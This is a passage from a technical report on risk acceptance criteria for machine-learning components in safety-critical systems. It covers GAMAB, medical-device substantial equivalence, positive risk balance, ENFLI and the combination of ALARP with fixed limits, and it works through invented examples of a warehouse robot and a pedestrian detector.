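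The more basic difficulty is that developers often use AI for jobs that no technical system could do before. For example, no existing machine judges whether a person is giving way. The assessor can instead compare the whole task of moving pallets among people, which forklifts have done for decades. But the reference then includes a human driver, so the comparison becomes a positive risk balance.

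GAMAB can also perpetuate poor safety, because a new product only has to be as safe as the existing one. The European rail rule guards against this by requiring a reference system that would still qualify for approval today.

### Substantial equivalence for medical devices

Many new medical devices in the United States reach the market through a similar comparison. Under the 510(k) procedure, which dates back to a 1976 law, the manufacturer must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale (the predicate). The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If it works differently, the manufacturer must also show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and does not raise different questions of safety.

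In an invented example, a predicate program that marks suspected tumours on X-ray images finds 450 of 500 tumours (90%), and a new neural network finds 455 in another set of 500 (91%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.6 percentage points worse to 4.6 points better. The network passes if the manufacturer and the regulator have agreed that up to 5 points worse still counts as equivalent, but it fails on the same data if they have agreed on 2 points. The permitted margin is therefore the real risk acceptance criterion, and the assessor should ask who chose it and why.

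Comparing each new device only with its predecessor can also let performance decline over time. If each device may be 3 percentage points worse than the last, the detection rate can fall from 90% to 75% over five generations without any device failing the comparison. Manufacturers can prevent this by also comparing the device with a fixed reference, such as the first device in the chain or the performance of experienced radiologists.

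The way a hospital uses the device matters as much as its detection rate. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) use cancer screening as an example in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. They expect the required rates of correct and false alarms to take account of how well human experts perform the task and how closely someone checks the output. Suppose the predicate misses 10% of tumours and a radiologist who reads every image afterwards catches half of those, so 5% go unnoticed. If the new network screens out images it classes as healthy and no radiologist reads them, 9% go unnoticed, although the network itself misses slightly fewer tumours than the predicate. An assessor should treat that as a new use, for which the predicate is not a fair reference.

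### Positive risk balance against human performance

When AI takes over a task from people, the obvious benchmark is how safely people do it. Dong and colleagues see using this benchmark as the common trend for systems that contain machine learning. In road traffic, the criterion is called positive risk balance. According to *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), it requires an automated vehicle to cause a lower risk of injury and death than a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver.

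The idea became prominent through the ethics commission that advised the German transport ministry on automated driving. In 2017 the commission concluded that licensing an automated system is justifiable only if the system promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) reports that one aim of the ISO 5083 project was to build a safety approach on the commission's recommendations.

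To calculate the balance, *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment* multiplies how often each scenario occurs by how likely a crash is and how serious the consequences are, then adds up the results for all scenarios in the operating conditions. The following example does this for the warehouse robot and the forklift it would replace. All the inputs are invented, including the assumption that half of all collisions cause a serious injury.

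| Scenario | Encounters with people per year | Forklift collisions per 10 million encounters | Robot collisions per 10 million encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open aisle | 180,000 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Blind corner | 20,000 | 10 | 15 |

The forklift causes 0.036 collisions a year in the aisles and 0.020 at the corners. Half of these collisions cause a serious injury, which gives 0.028 serious injuries a year, or one every 36 years. The robot causes 0.009 collisions a year in the aisles and 0.030 at the corners, which gives 0.0195 serious injuries a year, or one every 51 years. The robot's risk is about 30% lower, so the risk balance is positive.

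That result depends on which forklift drivers are the baseline. Suppose a quarter of the forklift injuries happen because the driver is looking at a phone. Without those cases, the forklift rate falls to 0.021, and the robot is only 7% better. The company could reasonably argue for the full rate, because distracted drivers are part of the operation the robot replaces. The workers' representatives could reply that the company could ban phones, and that a robot shouldn't get credit for solving a problem that has a cheaper solution. The attentive driver is the fairer baseline, at least where a ban would work.

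The baseline must also come from the same operating conditions as the system being assessed. Junietz and colleagues note that the overall risk of car traffic is at least ten times that of motorway driving. An automated motorway driving system that only had to beat the average for all roads could therefore be far more dangerous than the drivers it replaces. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds this weakness in UN Regulation 157, an approval rule for automated driving, which takes human driving as its baseline but doesn't tie the criterion to the operating conditions. The EU's Regulation 2022/1426 does tie its criterion to them.

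The average also does not show who bears the risk. In the example, injuries at the blind corners rise by half, from 0.010 to 0.015 a year, so people who pack boxes there are worse off even though people who walk the aisles are much safer. The company could require a positive balance for every group as well as overall. Applied strictly, this rule could block a robot that prevents many injuries but slightly increases one person's risk. In this warehouse, slowing the robot at corners would probably solve the problem.

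Junietz and colleagues treat people outside the automated car separately, because they gain little from it and didn't choose it. The new risks should cause at most 0.25 deaths per million of these people per year, a tenth of the MEM limit. The requirement on each car becomes stricter as the number of automated cars grows. They calculate that it becomes stricter than the limit for users at about 1.6 million automated vehicles in Germany.

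Averages are also a problem when they combine different kinds of harm. If a robot kills fewer people but breaks more legs, whether it counts as safer depends on how many broken legs equal one death. Junietz and colleagues assume that each level of severity is ten times worse than the one below, and state that no standard weighting exists. *Risk Management Core* (2023) adds that acceptance criteria come in different units, such as deaths or severe accidents per year, which makes them hard to compare with a system's remaining risk. Reporting deaths and injuries separately before combining them is safer, because readers can then see whether the balance depends on the weighting.

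Some harms are too rare to compare before the product is in use. To be 95% confident that the robot causes fewer serious injuries than the forklift's 0.028 a year, the company would need about 107 warehouses to run the robot for a year without one. Junietz and colleagues consider it impossible to give a statistical proof for fatal road accidents before vehicles go on the market. They propose selling only a few vehicles at first and monitoring accidents and near misses.

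The supporting data come from aviation, where each new generation of airliners had a higher fatal accident rate at first and the lowest of any generation after five to ten years. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because pilots supervise an airliner's automation throughout the flight and aviation authorities collect reports of critical situations much more strictly than is done for road traffic.

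For society as a whole, Junietz and colleagues would let the fatal accident rate on German motorways rise by the equivalent of about 23 fatal accidents a year while automated cars are being introduced. This is one standard deviation of the recent trend, so it would be hard to distinguish from chance. Once all cars are automated, the rate should be three standard deviations below the trend. Junietz and colleagues acknowledge that early users and bystanders may be harmed for the sake of later improvements. But an increase too small to notice in the statistics can still kill people, and being hard to detect doesn't make it acceptable to them.

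A positive risk balance can't provide a target for harms that people never cause. For example, a faulty software update could simultaneously stop every robot in a company from detecting workers in a new uniform. Human forklift drivers provide no baseline for such a failure, so the assessor needs a fixed limit, such as one derived from minimum endogenous mortality (MEM).

Finally, being slightly safer than people may not be enough. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) argues that autonomous vehicles will have to be significantly safer than human drivers to be widely accepted, partly for psychological reasons. Dong and colleagues cite studies of targets that range from matching human drivers to a rate a hundred times lower.

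### Numerical limits in law and regulation

Laws rarely set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. For example, the UN body that writes vehicle rules requires that an automated vehicle "shall not cause any non-tolerable risk" (quoted in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*). The same paper notes that authorities already set risk limits implicitly, such as through speed limits, which trade safety against traffic flow.

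As adopted in 2022, EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the approval of fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to define acceptance criteria for their operating conditions. It gives an indicative rate of 10^-7 deaths per hour of operation, or 100 per billion hours, which manufacturers could use but are not bound by. The rate comes from accident data for existing vehicles and applies to comparable transport services. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* finds it unclear how manufacturers should address anything beyond such accident statistics, for instance who bears the risk.

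Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or drunk. It is also harder to measure, because accident statistics do not record how often careful and competent drivers crash. An assessor has to estimate that rate, perhaps by removing accidents that involve alcohol, speeding or distraction, along with the kilometres those drivers covered.

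The rail targets of 10^-9 and 10^-7 failures per hour are the firmest numbers, but they apply only to individual functions of electrical, electronic and programmable systems. The regulation forbids using them as a target for a whole national railway. Elsewhere, applicants may need a more ad hoc justification, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Risk acceptance*.

### Effectively no fleet incidents

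Each of the rates above can look tiny to one driver and still lead to deaths across a large fleet. Fraunhofer's *What is an acceptable risk?* (2025), the preview of a conference talk, illustrates this with a limit of 10^-9 deaths per hour. Suppose a carmaker sells 100,000 cars and each uses a driver assistance system for 1,000 hours over its life. The system is then used for 100 million hours in total, so the carmaker should expect 0.1 deaths, and the chance of at least one death is about 10%. With a million cars, the expected number is 1 and the chance is 63%.

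Fraunhofer argues that mature safety-critical car systems do better than the usual criteria require. It therefore proposes a criterion called "effectively no fleet incidents" (ENFLI), under which the probability of a critical event should be so small that nobody expects one in the whole fleet during the product's life.

ENFLI preferably counts violations of safety goals instead of accidents, and weights them by criticality. The simplest way to set the weights is to use the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D. A violation at level D counts fully, and each lower level counts a tenth as much as the level above it, so 100 violations of a level B goal count as one at level D. Fraunhofer concedes that violations of two goals with the same level can differ greatly in how often they injure someone. It recommends finer weights where experts can justify them, and accepts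 that the method may be unusable where they cannot.

A limit per fleet allows fewer critical events per hour of use as the fleet grows. If the permitted chance of any incident is 1%, a fleet with 100 million hours of use may have at most 0.1 critical events per billion hours, and a manufacturer with ten times as many cars must be ten times safer. Splitting the same cars between ten companies would relax the requirement for each of them, although people on the road would face the same risk. ENFLI is therefore a better measure of a manufacturer's exposure to recalls and lawsuits than of the risk to a person. Its defenders can reply that a single design fault affects the whole fleet at once, so a larger fleet justifies more care.

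The stronger objection is that ENFLI could keep a life-saving system off the road. At the motorway rate of 150 deaths per billion hours, human drivers would have about 15 fatal accidents in 100 million hours. A system that caused 5 in the same time would prevent 10 deaths and still fail ENFLI by a wide margin. The criterion makes more sense for assistance systems that leave the driver in charge but add a new hazard, such as emergency braking without cause, because every such incident is one that the system introduced.

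### The criteria applied to one system

The next table applies the criteria to the motorway system, assuming 40 hours of use per person per year and a fleet that drives 100 million hours in total. The table omits substantial equivalence because that criterion applies to medical devices. The 50% margin for positive risk balance and the 1% chance for ENFLI are invented.

| Criterion | Basis of the limit | Limit per billion hours | Number in the whole fleet |
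|---|---|---|---|
| GAMAB plus MEM allowance, for users | 8.6 deaths per million users per year | 215 deaths | 21.5 |
| GAMAB | Current motorway driving | 150 deaths | 15 |
| Indicative rate in EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Accident data for existing vehicles | 100 deaths | 10 |
| Positive risk balance | Half the current motorway rate | 75 deaths | 7.5 |
| MEM | 2.5 deaths per million people per year | 63 deaths | 6.3 |
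| ENFLI | 1% chance of any critical event in the fleet | 0.1 critical events | 0.01 |

The first five limits differ by less than a factor of four, which is small given how differently people arrive at them. ENFLI's limit is over 600 times stricter than MEM's, even though ENFLI's counts critical safety goal violations, many of which would not kill anyone.

The close agreement among the first five partly depends on assuming 40 hours of use a year. If people used the system for 400 hours, the MEM limit would fall to about 6 deaths per billion hours, while the GAMAB limit would stay at 150. An assessor should therefore repeat the calculation with other plausible inputs before accepting a target. The European rail regulation has a similar test for explicit risk estimates, under which minor changes in the assumptions must not lead to significantly different requirements.

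## Combining a fixed limit with the duty to reduce risk further

A product satisfies a criterion such as MEM once its risk is below the limit. British law also requires the risk to be reduced further if this can be done at a reasonable cost, a duty known as making risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In 2021, researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for software engineering, proposed requiring developers of AI components to satisfy both ALARP and a fixed limit.

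### Three regions of risk

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, has published limits that accompany the British duty. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces them to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* applies the same framework to hazards in general and divides risks into three regions.

In the unacceptable region, the company must reduce the risk or stop the activity whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons. In the tolerable region, people accept the risk for the sake of benefits such as jobs or cheaper goods, provided that it is ALARP and that someone reviews it periodically. In the broadly acceptable region, the risk is comparable to those that people regard as trivial in daily life. For the risk of death, HSE draws the boundaries as follows:

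| Boundary | Workers, per person per year | Public, per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Between unacceptable and tolerable | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Between tolerable and broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

HSE calls these figures guidelines. Inspectors do not usually ask for further measures below the lower boundary, but the company must still take any reasonably practicable measure to reduce risk.

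HSE's upper limit for workers is very lenient. HSE compares it with the death rates of whole industries, and even in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), only 1 in 12,984 workers died in 1999/2000. One learned component could account for only a small share of such a limit. The MEM limit of 2.5 deaths per million people per year is 400 times stricter and lies near the bottom of the tolerable region.

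### The test of gross disproportion

The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 court case, Edwards v National Coal Board, about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. As HSE explains, the Court of Appeal required the owner to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner could omit a measure only if the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk. In numbers, a company may refuse a measure if:

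cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

HSE has no formula for the factor, but the factor should rise with the risk. HSE says its nuclear inspectors start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, they start from 2 where the risk is low and 10 where it is high.

Suppose the robots in one warehouse permanently disable someone about once in 50 years, or 0.02 times a year. A pressure-sensitive bumper would halve that rate, and the robots will run for ten years, so the bumpers would prevent 0.1 injuries. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* values the prevention of such an injury at £207,200 in 2003 prices. An assessor would need current values and would add deaths and lesser injuries, but the method is the same:

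benefit = 0.1 × £207,200 = £20,720

highest proportionate cost = 3 × £20,720 = £62,160

If the bumpers cost £45,000 to fit and maintain, they cost about 2.2 times what they are worth. An ordinary business case would reject them, but ALARP requires the company to fit them. At £100,000 the ratio would be 4.8, which seems to justify refusing. However, HSE warns that the inputs can be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more, and that exceeding the disproportion factor by less than this is not a compelling reason to refuse. If the uncertainty is a factor of 3, refusing is convincing only when the bumpers cost more than about £186,000.

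The amount a duty holder should spend on reducing a risk depends heavily on the estimated probability of harm. In HSE's example, an explosion at a chemical plant could kill 20 people and injure 340, but the estimated chance is 1 in 100,000 a year. Eliminating that risk for 25 years is worth £9,283, and applying a disproportion factor of 10 raises the justified spending to about £93,000. If the true chance were ten times higher, the justified spending would be ten times higher too. For a learned component, this probability is often the least certain figure in the calculation.

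The company can count lost production as a cost, including work lost because a more cautious setting makes the robot wait more often, even though changing the setting costs nothing. It can't argue that it is unable to afford a measure, because HSE ignores a firm's size and finances. A start-up therefore has to collect the same extra training data as a large manufacturer would.

HSE also doesn't accept a cost-benefit analysis as a reason to tolerate an intolerable risk or to ignore recognised good practice. Following good practice is usually enough to meet the duty to reduce risk without any calculation, but developers of learned components seldom have good practice to follow.

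### Why neither rule is enough alone

A developer can satisfy ALARP with a component that is far too dangerous. Fraunhofer researchers writing in 2021 give the example of a state-of-the-art traffic sign recogniser that might misread one stop sign in 200. A car that passes ten stop signs a day would misread one about every 20 days. The developers may have done everything reasonable to reduce the risk, but the car should not rely on that recogniser alone.

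That figure is historical, but the gap was widespread at the time. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, report that models for common classification tasks were typically wrong in 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 cases, even after developers had applied many established measures. A safety function at the highest integrity level, SIL 4, may fail in at most 1 in 10,000 demands.

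*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) suggests that ALARP could also help where a general-purpose AI model has a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe so large that its severity seems infinite. Cost-benefit reasoning handles this case badly, because preventing an infinite harm would justify unlimited spending. HSE holds that society finds some consequences too extreme to accept, however unlikely, and a rule that only balances costs and benefits can't account for this.

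A fixed limit has the opposite weakness, because it gives the developer no reason to improve a component that already passes. Suppose the robot may wrongly report "giving way" in at most 10 of every 1,000 encounters with people who are not giving way, and the component does so in 9. The developer can meet the limit without buying a £200 lens hood that would reduce this to 5. HSE's figures suggest that if farms had only had to meet the limit of 1 in 1,000, 13 times as many workers could have died without the farms exceeding it.

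A fixed limit can also become outdated. The Fraunhofer researchers favour ALARP for AI partly because what is reasonably practicable changes with the technology. When a safer method becomes affordable, developers have to adopt it without waiting for a committee to revise the limit.

### Two claims about one component

The Fraunhofer researchers build both rules into the assurance case, the structured argument that the component is safe. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework to Argue Quantitative Safety Targets in Assurance Cases*, summarise the structure. The top claim, that the component is sufficiently safe, rests on two separate claims:

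- The safety risk is as low as reasonably practicable.
- The component meets its quantitative safety target.

The target comes from a criterion such as MEM, GAMAB or positive risk balance. The researchers use the example of the component that judges whether a person is giving way to the warehouse robot. They assume a target derived from a positive risk balance, which allows the component to falsely detect a give-way signal in at most one of N cases. They leave N open because it depends on the application.

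A single curve can show how the fixed limit relates to the duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). It plots the remaining uncertainty, meaning the probability of a dangerous error, against the effort spent on reducing it. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. The fixed limit is a horizontal line, and the component meets it at point A, where the curve crosses the line. At point B, further effort stops being worthwhile, and ALARP is satisfied.

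Reaching point A isn't enough, because the developers can only estimate the true error rate from a sample of test cases. They need to reach point C, which gives them enough margin that the test can confirm the target at the chosen confidence level. They therefore have to keep working until they have passed both B and C.

If B comes later, ALARP requires the developers to continue after they have met the target. If C comes later, they must put in more effort than ALARP requires in order to meet the target. The researchers say that whether anyone should attempt such a product is an interesting question, but not directly a safety question. If the curve flattens out above the line, as it did for the stop signs, no amount of effort on that model will meet the target. The developers then have to narrow the task, add other protection or give up the application.

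Each claim draws on evidence from particular phases of the component's life:

| Phase | Work on the robot's component | Supports ALARP | Supports the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Define "giving way", the operating conditions and the permitted rate of false signals | Yes | Yes |
| Construction | Choose and train the model | Yes | No |
| Analysis | Study its errors on validation data and send it back for improvement | Yes | No |
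| Testing | Measure its error rate on new, representative data | No | Yes |
| Operation | Collect errors for the next version and detect unsuitable conditions | Yes | Yes |

Specification supports both claims because it guides the later work and defines the target and where the target applies. Construction can improve the component, but careful training doesn't show how often the component fails. Analysis includes test-like measurements, but developers use them to choose and improve the model, so the model may do better on the images used for those measurements than on new ones.

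Testing supports only the fixed limit because it is meant to measure the finished component. If the robot's component fails and the developers use the images it failed on to improve it, those images become analysis data, and the next test needs new ones. The researchers therefore give training, analysis and test data separate life cycles rather than a single "data" phase.

During operation, developers can further reduce risk, as ALARP requires, by using field data to improve the component or by making the robot slow down when it detects poor lighting. Checking that the robot still operates in the conditions assumed in the test helps show that the component still meets the fixed limit. If the company moves the robot to a warehouse where people wear different clothing, the old test result may no longer apply.

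Separating the fixed limit from the duty to reduce risk further helps an assessor reject two arguments: that a long list of good training practices proves the error rate is below the limit, and that a passed test excuses the developers from making cheap improvements. In *An Assurance Case Pattern to Argue Quantitative Safety Targets for AI Components*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues provide a standard wording for the ALARP claim in each phase: the phase's safety measures reduce the probability of safety violations as much as reasonably practicable.

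Adler and Klaes add two steps before developers make any claim about the model. Developers should first show that conventional software could hardly do the task. They should then reduce the consequences of the model's errors as far as reasonably practicable, for example with plausibility checks. These steps matter because applying ALARP only to the model would never lead anyone to replace it.

### When to stop improving the model

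To argue that risk is ALARP, developers have to show that they did enough in each phase, but for most AI measures nobody knows how much is enough. For example, the researchers knew of no practical experience or empirical evidence showing what level of neuron coverage makes a test sufficient. They also think that in most cases it isn't reasonable to prescribe a type of network or a minimum number of training rounds.

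Under the proposed stopping rule, developers monitor how much each measure improves the component and continue until the improvement levels off. For example, they continue a random search for better training settings as long as the model improves by a reasonable amount.

The researchers don't give a figure for "reasonable", but HSE's cost-benefit test can supply one. Suppose the warehouse robots have 20,000 encounters a year with people who are not giving way. At first the component wrongly reports "giving way" in 20 of every 1,000, which makes 400 false signals a year. If one false signal in 20,000 permanently disables someone, the robots cause the 0.02 injuries a year assumed in the bumper calculation. Over ten years, preventing one false signal per 1,000 encounters is then worth £2,072. The developers try these improvements in order:

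| Improvement | Cost | False signals per 1,000, before and after | Benefit | Cost ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add training images taken in poor light | £12,000 | 20 → 11 | £18,648 | 0.6 |
| Have a second person check the labels | £8,000 | 11 → 7 | £8,288 | 1.0 |
| Search for better training settings | £6,000 | 7 → 5.5 | £3,108 | 1.9 |
| Train a larger network | £8,000 | 5.5 → 4.7 | £1,658 | 4.8 |
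| Add more images of the same kind | £12,000 | 4.7 → 4.4 | £622 | 19.3 |

With a disproportion factor of 3, the first three improvements are clearly required. The larger network's cost-to-benefit ratio exceeds the factor, but by less than the possible error in the inputs, so a cautious assessor would still ask for it. The last improvement costs more than 19 times its benefit, so the rule does not require it, and the required reductions end at 4.7 false signals per 1,000.

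If the limit is 10 per 1,000, the component met it after the second improvement, and the developers had to make the next two only because of ALARP. If the limit is 2 per 1,000, the developers had good reason to stop but still can't use the component.

The rule has two weaknesses that the table does not show. The developers usually learn how much an improvement helps only after they have paid for it, so they have to predict the benefit of the next one from the trend. The curve may also level off only because they have run out of ideas. More images of the same kind hardly helped, but a depth camera might have. An assessor should therefore ask what else the developers considered, including changes to the rest of the robot.

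Small improvements are also hard to measure. On 10,000 validation images of people who are not giving way, the last step reduces errors from 47 to 44, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The results also change when the company adopts other measures. If it installs the bumpers and they halve the chance that a false signal injures someone, each improvement to the model brings half as much benefit. The larger network then costs almost ten times its benefit, and the company can reasonably reject it.

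*Interpreting ALARP* (Menon, Bloomfield and Clement, 2013) identifies a related mistake in safety arguments from several industries. Developers claim that the whole system is ALARP because they have reduced the risk from each hazard to ALARP, usually without justifying that inference. The inference can fail because measures interact. For instance, protecting a submarine against fire may increase the risk of drowning. A measure can also be too expensive for one system but worthwhile if several share the cost, as ten warehouses could do for one better model. The assessor should therefore apply the ALARP test to the whole robot, and where possible to every site that uses the model.

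A more formal rule exists for deciding when to stop testing. In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) studied a neural network that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. They compared manual inspection, automatic classification, and a hybrid in which an inspector checks welds that the network classes as having a serious defect. They then calculated how much a project should pay for further checks of the network's reliability, based on whether the results could change the choice of method.

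The network had correctly classified all 60 test images showing one serious defect, lack of penetration. With so few images, the statistical model still gave a 1 in 64 chance that the network would call such a weld sound. At an average failure cost of about £97,500, this risk added an expected cost of roughly £1,500 per weld, so manual inspection remained the cheapest method for those welds. Further checks would be worth at most £5,107 for 100 of them. They would be worth nothing for sound welds, because no plausible result would change the choice of method.

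This rule puts testing effort where it can affect a decision. However, Di Francesco and colleagues use no disproportion factor. They stop when the cost exceeds the benefit, which is earlier than HSE's test would allow. They also measure harm as an expected financial cost, which sets no upper limit on the risk to any person, so the fixed limit is still needed alongside the rule.

### Objections and later work

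The Fraunhofer researchers expect critics to attack the ALARP claim by arguing that engineers don't yet know enough about which measures work, alone or in combination. They also expect critics to challenge the claim that the component meets its target by pointing to the lack of practical experience and empirical evidence. The researchers reply that manufacturers should collect data in operation, and that market monitoring can add to it. Over time, the data would show which arguments hold, and the results could go into standards.

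That reply is sound for later products, but it doesn't help the people who work near the first robots. Until such data exist, an assessor can require a slower robot, a separate scanner or a small first deployment.

Later work has developed the scheme but has not tested it on a real product. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) keeps both ALARP and the numerical target, and adds runtime checks to the argument that the target is met. In its example, the probability that a component makes a safety-related error without warning must be below 0.002. The stop sign recogniser has an error rate of 0.005, so it would meet that target only if runtime checks caught most of its errors.

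Adler and Klaes presented the approach at a workshop with experts from industry, German accident insurers and standards bodies. Participants noted that two auditors might judge the same argument differently, because there are no objective criteria for accepting it. Checklists can be faster and cheaper, and few people know both safety engineering and data science well enough to write or audit such an argument. Adler and Klaes recommend experimental spaces where companies can try the approach, and note that manufacturing has far fewer such projects than the car industry.

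## Deciding which errors of the component are unsafe

A target such as "an error probability below 0.002" has no definite meaning until the assessor and the developers agree on what counts as an error and what to divide the errors by. Without that agreement, the developers can report true figures but choose the way of counting that makes their component look best.

### One detector, five error rates

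Suppose a car with a pedestrian detector approaches a crossing 100 times and takes 30 images each time. Every image shows four people, one on the crossing and three on the pavement. The test therefore contains 3,000 images of 400 people, who appear 12,000 times in total. The detector misses 960 of these appearances.

| What the developers count | Errors | Out of | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images in which the detector misses anyone | 750 | 3,000 | 25% |
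| Missed appearances of a person | 960 | 12,000 | 8% |
| People the detector misses in all 30 images | 12 | 400 | 3% |
| Missed appearances of the person on the crossing | 60 | 3,000 | 2% |
| Approaches in which the detector never finds the person on the crossing | 1 | 100 | 1% |

All five rates describe the same outputs. Most of the misses concern people on the pavement, who are in no danger while they stay there. Of the 60 misses on the crossing, 30 concern one man whom the detector never finds, and he is the only person likely to be hit. The other 30 occur in single images from other approaches, and each time the detector finds the person again in the next image.

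The last row is therefore closest to the hazard. It is also the hardest to measure, because 12,000 appearances shrink to 100 approaches.

The choice also affects which model the developers prefer. Suppose they retrain the detector and it now misses 480 appearances, or 4%. If 90 of those misses come from three people on the crossing whom it never detects, the overall miss rate has halved, but the car would drive at three people instead of one.

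*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes a system that warns pilots when their aircraft taxis towards a "No Entry" sign. A neural network looks for the sign in a sequence of 12 images, and conventional software confirms the sign if the network found it in enough of them, in any order. A miss in one image is therefore harmless, but it is dangerous if the network detects a real sign in too few images for the software to confirm it. The sequence length is based on the aircraft's speed and braking, the pilot's reaction time and the distance at which the camera must detect the sign.

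*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks* sorts the errors of pedestrian detectors into categories and proposes a filtered miss rate based on those categories. Filtering makes sense if the assessor and the developers agree on the filter before the test. The filtered rate should still count people who could step into the car's path before the car has passed, such as a child at the kerb.

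### What makes an error safety-related

A safety-related error is a wrong, missing or late output of the component that can contribute to a hazard. Whether an error is safety-related depends on the situation and the rest of the system. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out that missing a pedestrian on a pavement may pose negligible risk, while missing one in the car's path could be catastrophic. The position of a false detection can also matter. In their study of lane detection, a false lane marking closer to the car than the real one is more dangerous than one further away.

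In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) calls a wrong output a safety-related failure only if later processing fails to compensate for it and it can lead to an unsafe action. For example, if the braking software tolerates the network missing an object in a single image, one such miss is not a safety-related failure. If an engineer removes that tolerance to make the car react faster, the rate of safety-related failures rises even though the network has not changed, so the assessor has to record which version of the surrounding software the definition assumes.

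False alarms can also affect safety. A car that brakes hard for a shadow may be hit from behind, whereas a warehouse robot that stops when nobody is there only loses time. A more sensitive detector misses fewer people but raises more false alarms, so each safety goal needs its own limit. Burton therefore treats safety assurance as an optimisation problem in which the limits may conflict.

Burton uses "detect a pedestrian in the road" as an example of a requirement that is too superficial. Developers still need to know who counts as a pedestrian, from what distance and how far hidden the detector must find them, and how many consecutive misses the system can tolerate. He writes the complete requirement as a contract:

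for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

A is the set of assumptions about the operating conditions, M(i) is the component's output, and G is the set of guarantees the output must meet whenever the assumptions hold. The guarantees can cover the task, accuracy, robustness to small changes, and confidence scores. For instance, about 80% of detections with a confidence score of 0.8 should be correct. Accuracy guarantees can also restrict how errors are distributed, such as by limiting consecutive misses or requiring similar error rates for children and adults.

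### Deriving requirements for a pedestrian crossing

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, derive such requirements for a self-driving car on British roads. The car drives itself only in daylight, in varying weather, and they assume that people cross only at the crossing. A stereo camera behind the windscreen delivers 30 images a second to a neural network, which draws a box around each pedestrian. Written out in full, the derivation runs like this:

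| Step | Result for the crossing |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car drives over the crossing while someone is on it. |
| Requirement on the car | The car shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. |
| Failure condition | The car has not reliably located the pedestrian by the time it must decide to brake. |
| Output that contributes to it | The detector misses the pedestrian too often or puts them in the wrong place. |
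| Performance requirement | From 50 metres, the detector shall identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing. It shall miss each of them in no more than 1 in 5 images and place them within 50 cm of their true position. |
| Robustness requirement | The detector shall perform like this in all situations within the operating conditions, and despite defined failures of other parts. |

The requirement on the car would apply even if the car contained no AI. The performance and robustness requirements would also apply to a conventional detector, and only the later steps deal with training.

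Gauerhof and colleagues conclude that a car travelling at 60 km/h needs around 50 metres to stop, assuming comfortable braking that takes off about 20 km/h per second on a damp road. Under those assumptions it needs only 25 metres, because it stops in three seconds at an average of 30 km/h. The car would travel 50 metres in three seconds if it didn't brake. The 50-metre figure is still defensible, since the other 25 metres give the car 1.5 seconds to confirm that a person is there and start braking. But the error would matter if someone reused the method for a 30 km/h zone, where it would leave only 0.75 seconds.

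The requirement allows the network to miss a person in 1 in 5 images. Tolerating some misses is reasonable, because the car's limited computing power means the network may not find everyone in every image, and the software that receives its output ignores changes that last a single image. But the requirement does not define the period to which "1 in 5" applies. If it applies over 90 images, or three seconds, it would allow 18 misses in a row, during which the car travels 10 metres. If it applies to any five consecutive images, it never allows two misses in a row. Only this stricter reading limits misses to the single-image changes that the software ignores.

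Gauerhof and colleagues judge that a permitted position error of 50 cm leaves pedestrians a sufficient safety margin, but they show no calculation. They also count a person as close to the crossing only within one metre of it. A detector that is 50 cm off could place someone waiting 80 cm away at 1.3 metres, outside this zone, and the car would treat that person as not going to cross. An assessor should ask for a wider zone or a smaller permitted error.

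They leave out the requirement that the car must not stop unnecessarily, which a real project would also need. Their assumption that everyone close to the crossing intends to cross makes unnecessary stops more likely.

Gauerhof and colleagues also give the developers 14 requirements on the data. The boxes that people draw around pedestrians in the images must contain the whole person, because a detector judged against a box that cuts off an arm could appear to meet the 50 cm limit while breaking it. The boxes must also be at most 10% larger than necessary, or free road would count as pedestrian. These requirements are easy to check. Five others require only a "sufficient range" of things such as weather, people or distances, so the assessor has to decide what is sufficient.

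### Checking a detector against these requirements

Gauerhof and colleagues then trained a detector on a public dataset recorded in North America and Eastern Europe. When they checked the data against their requirements, they found gaps that an accuracy figure would not have shown. The images contained no British pelican crossings, no people with disabilities and nobody with an umbrella. Most pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres.

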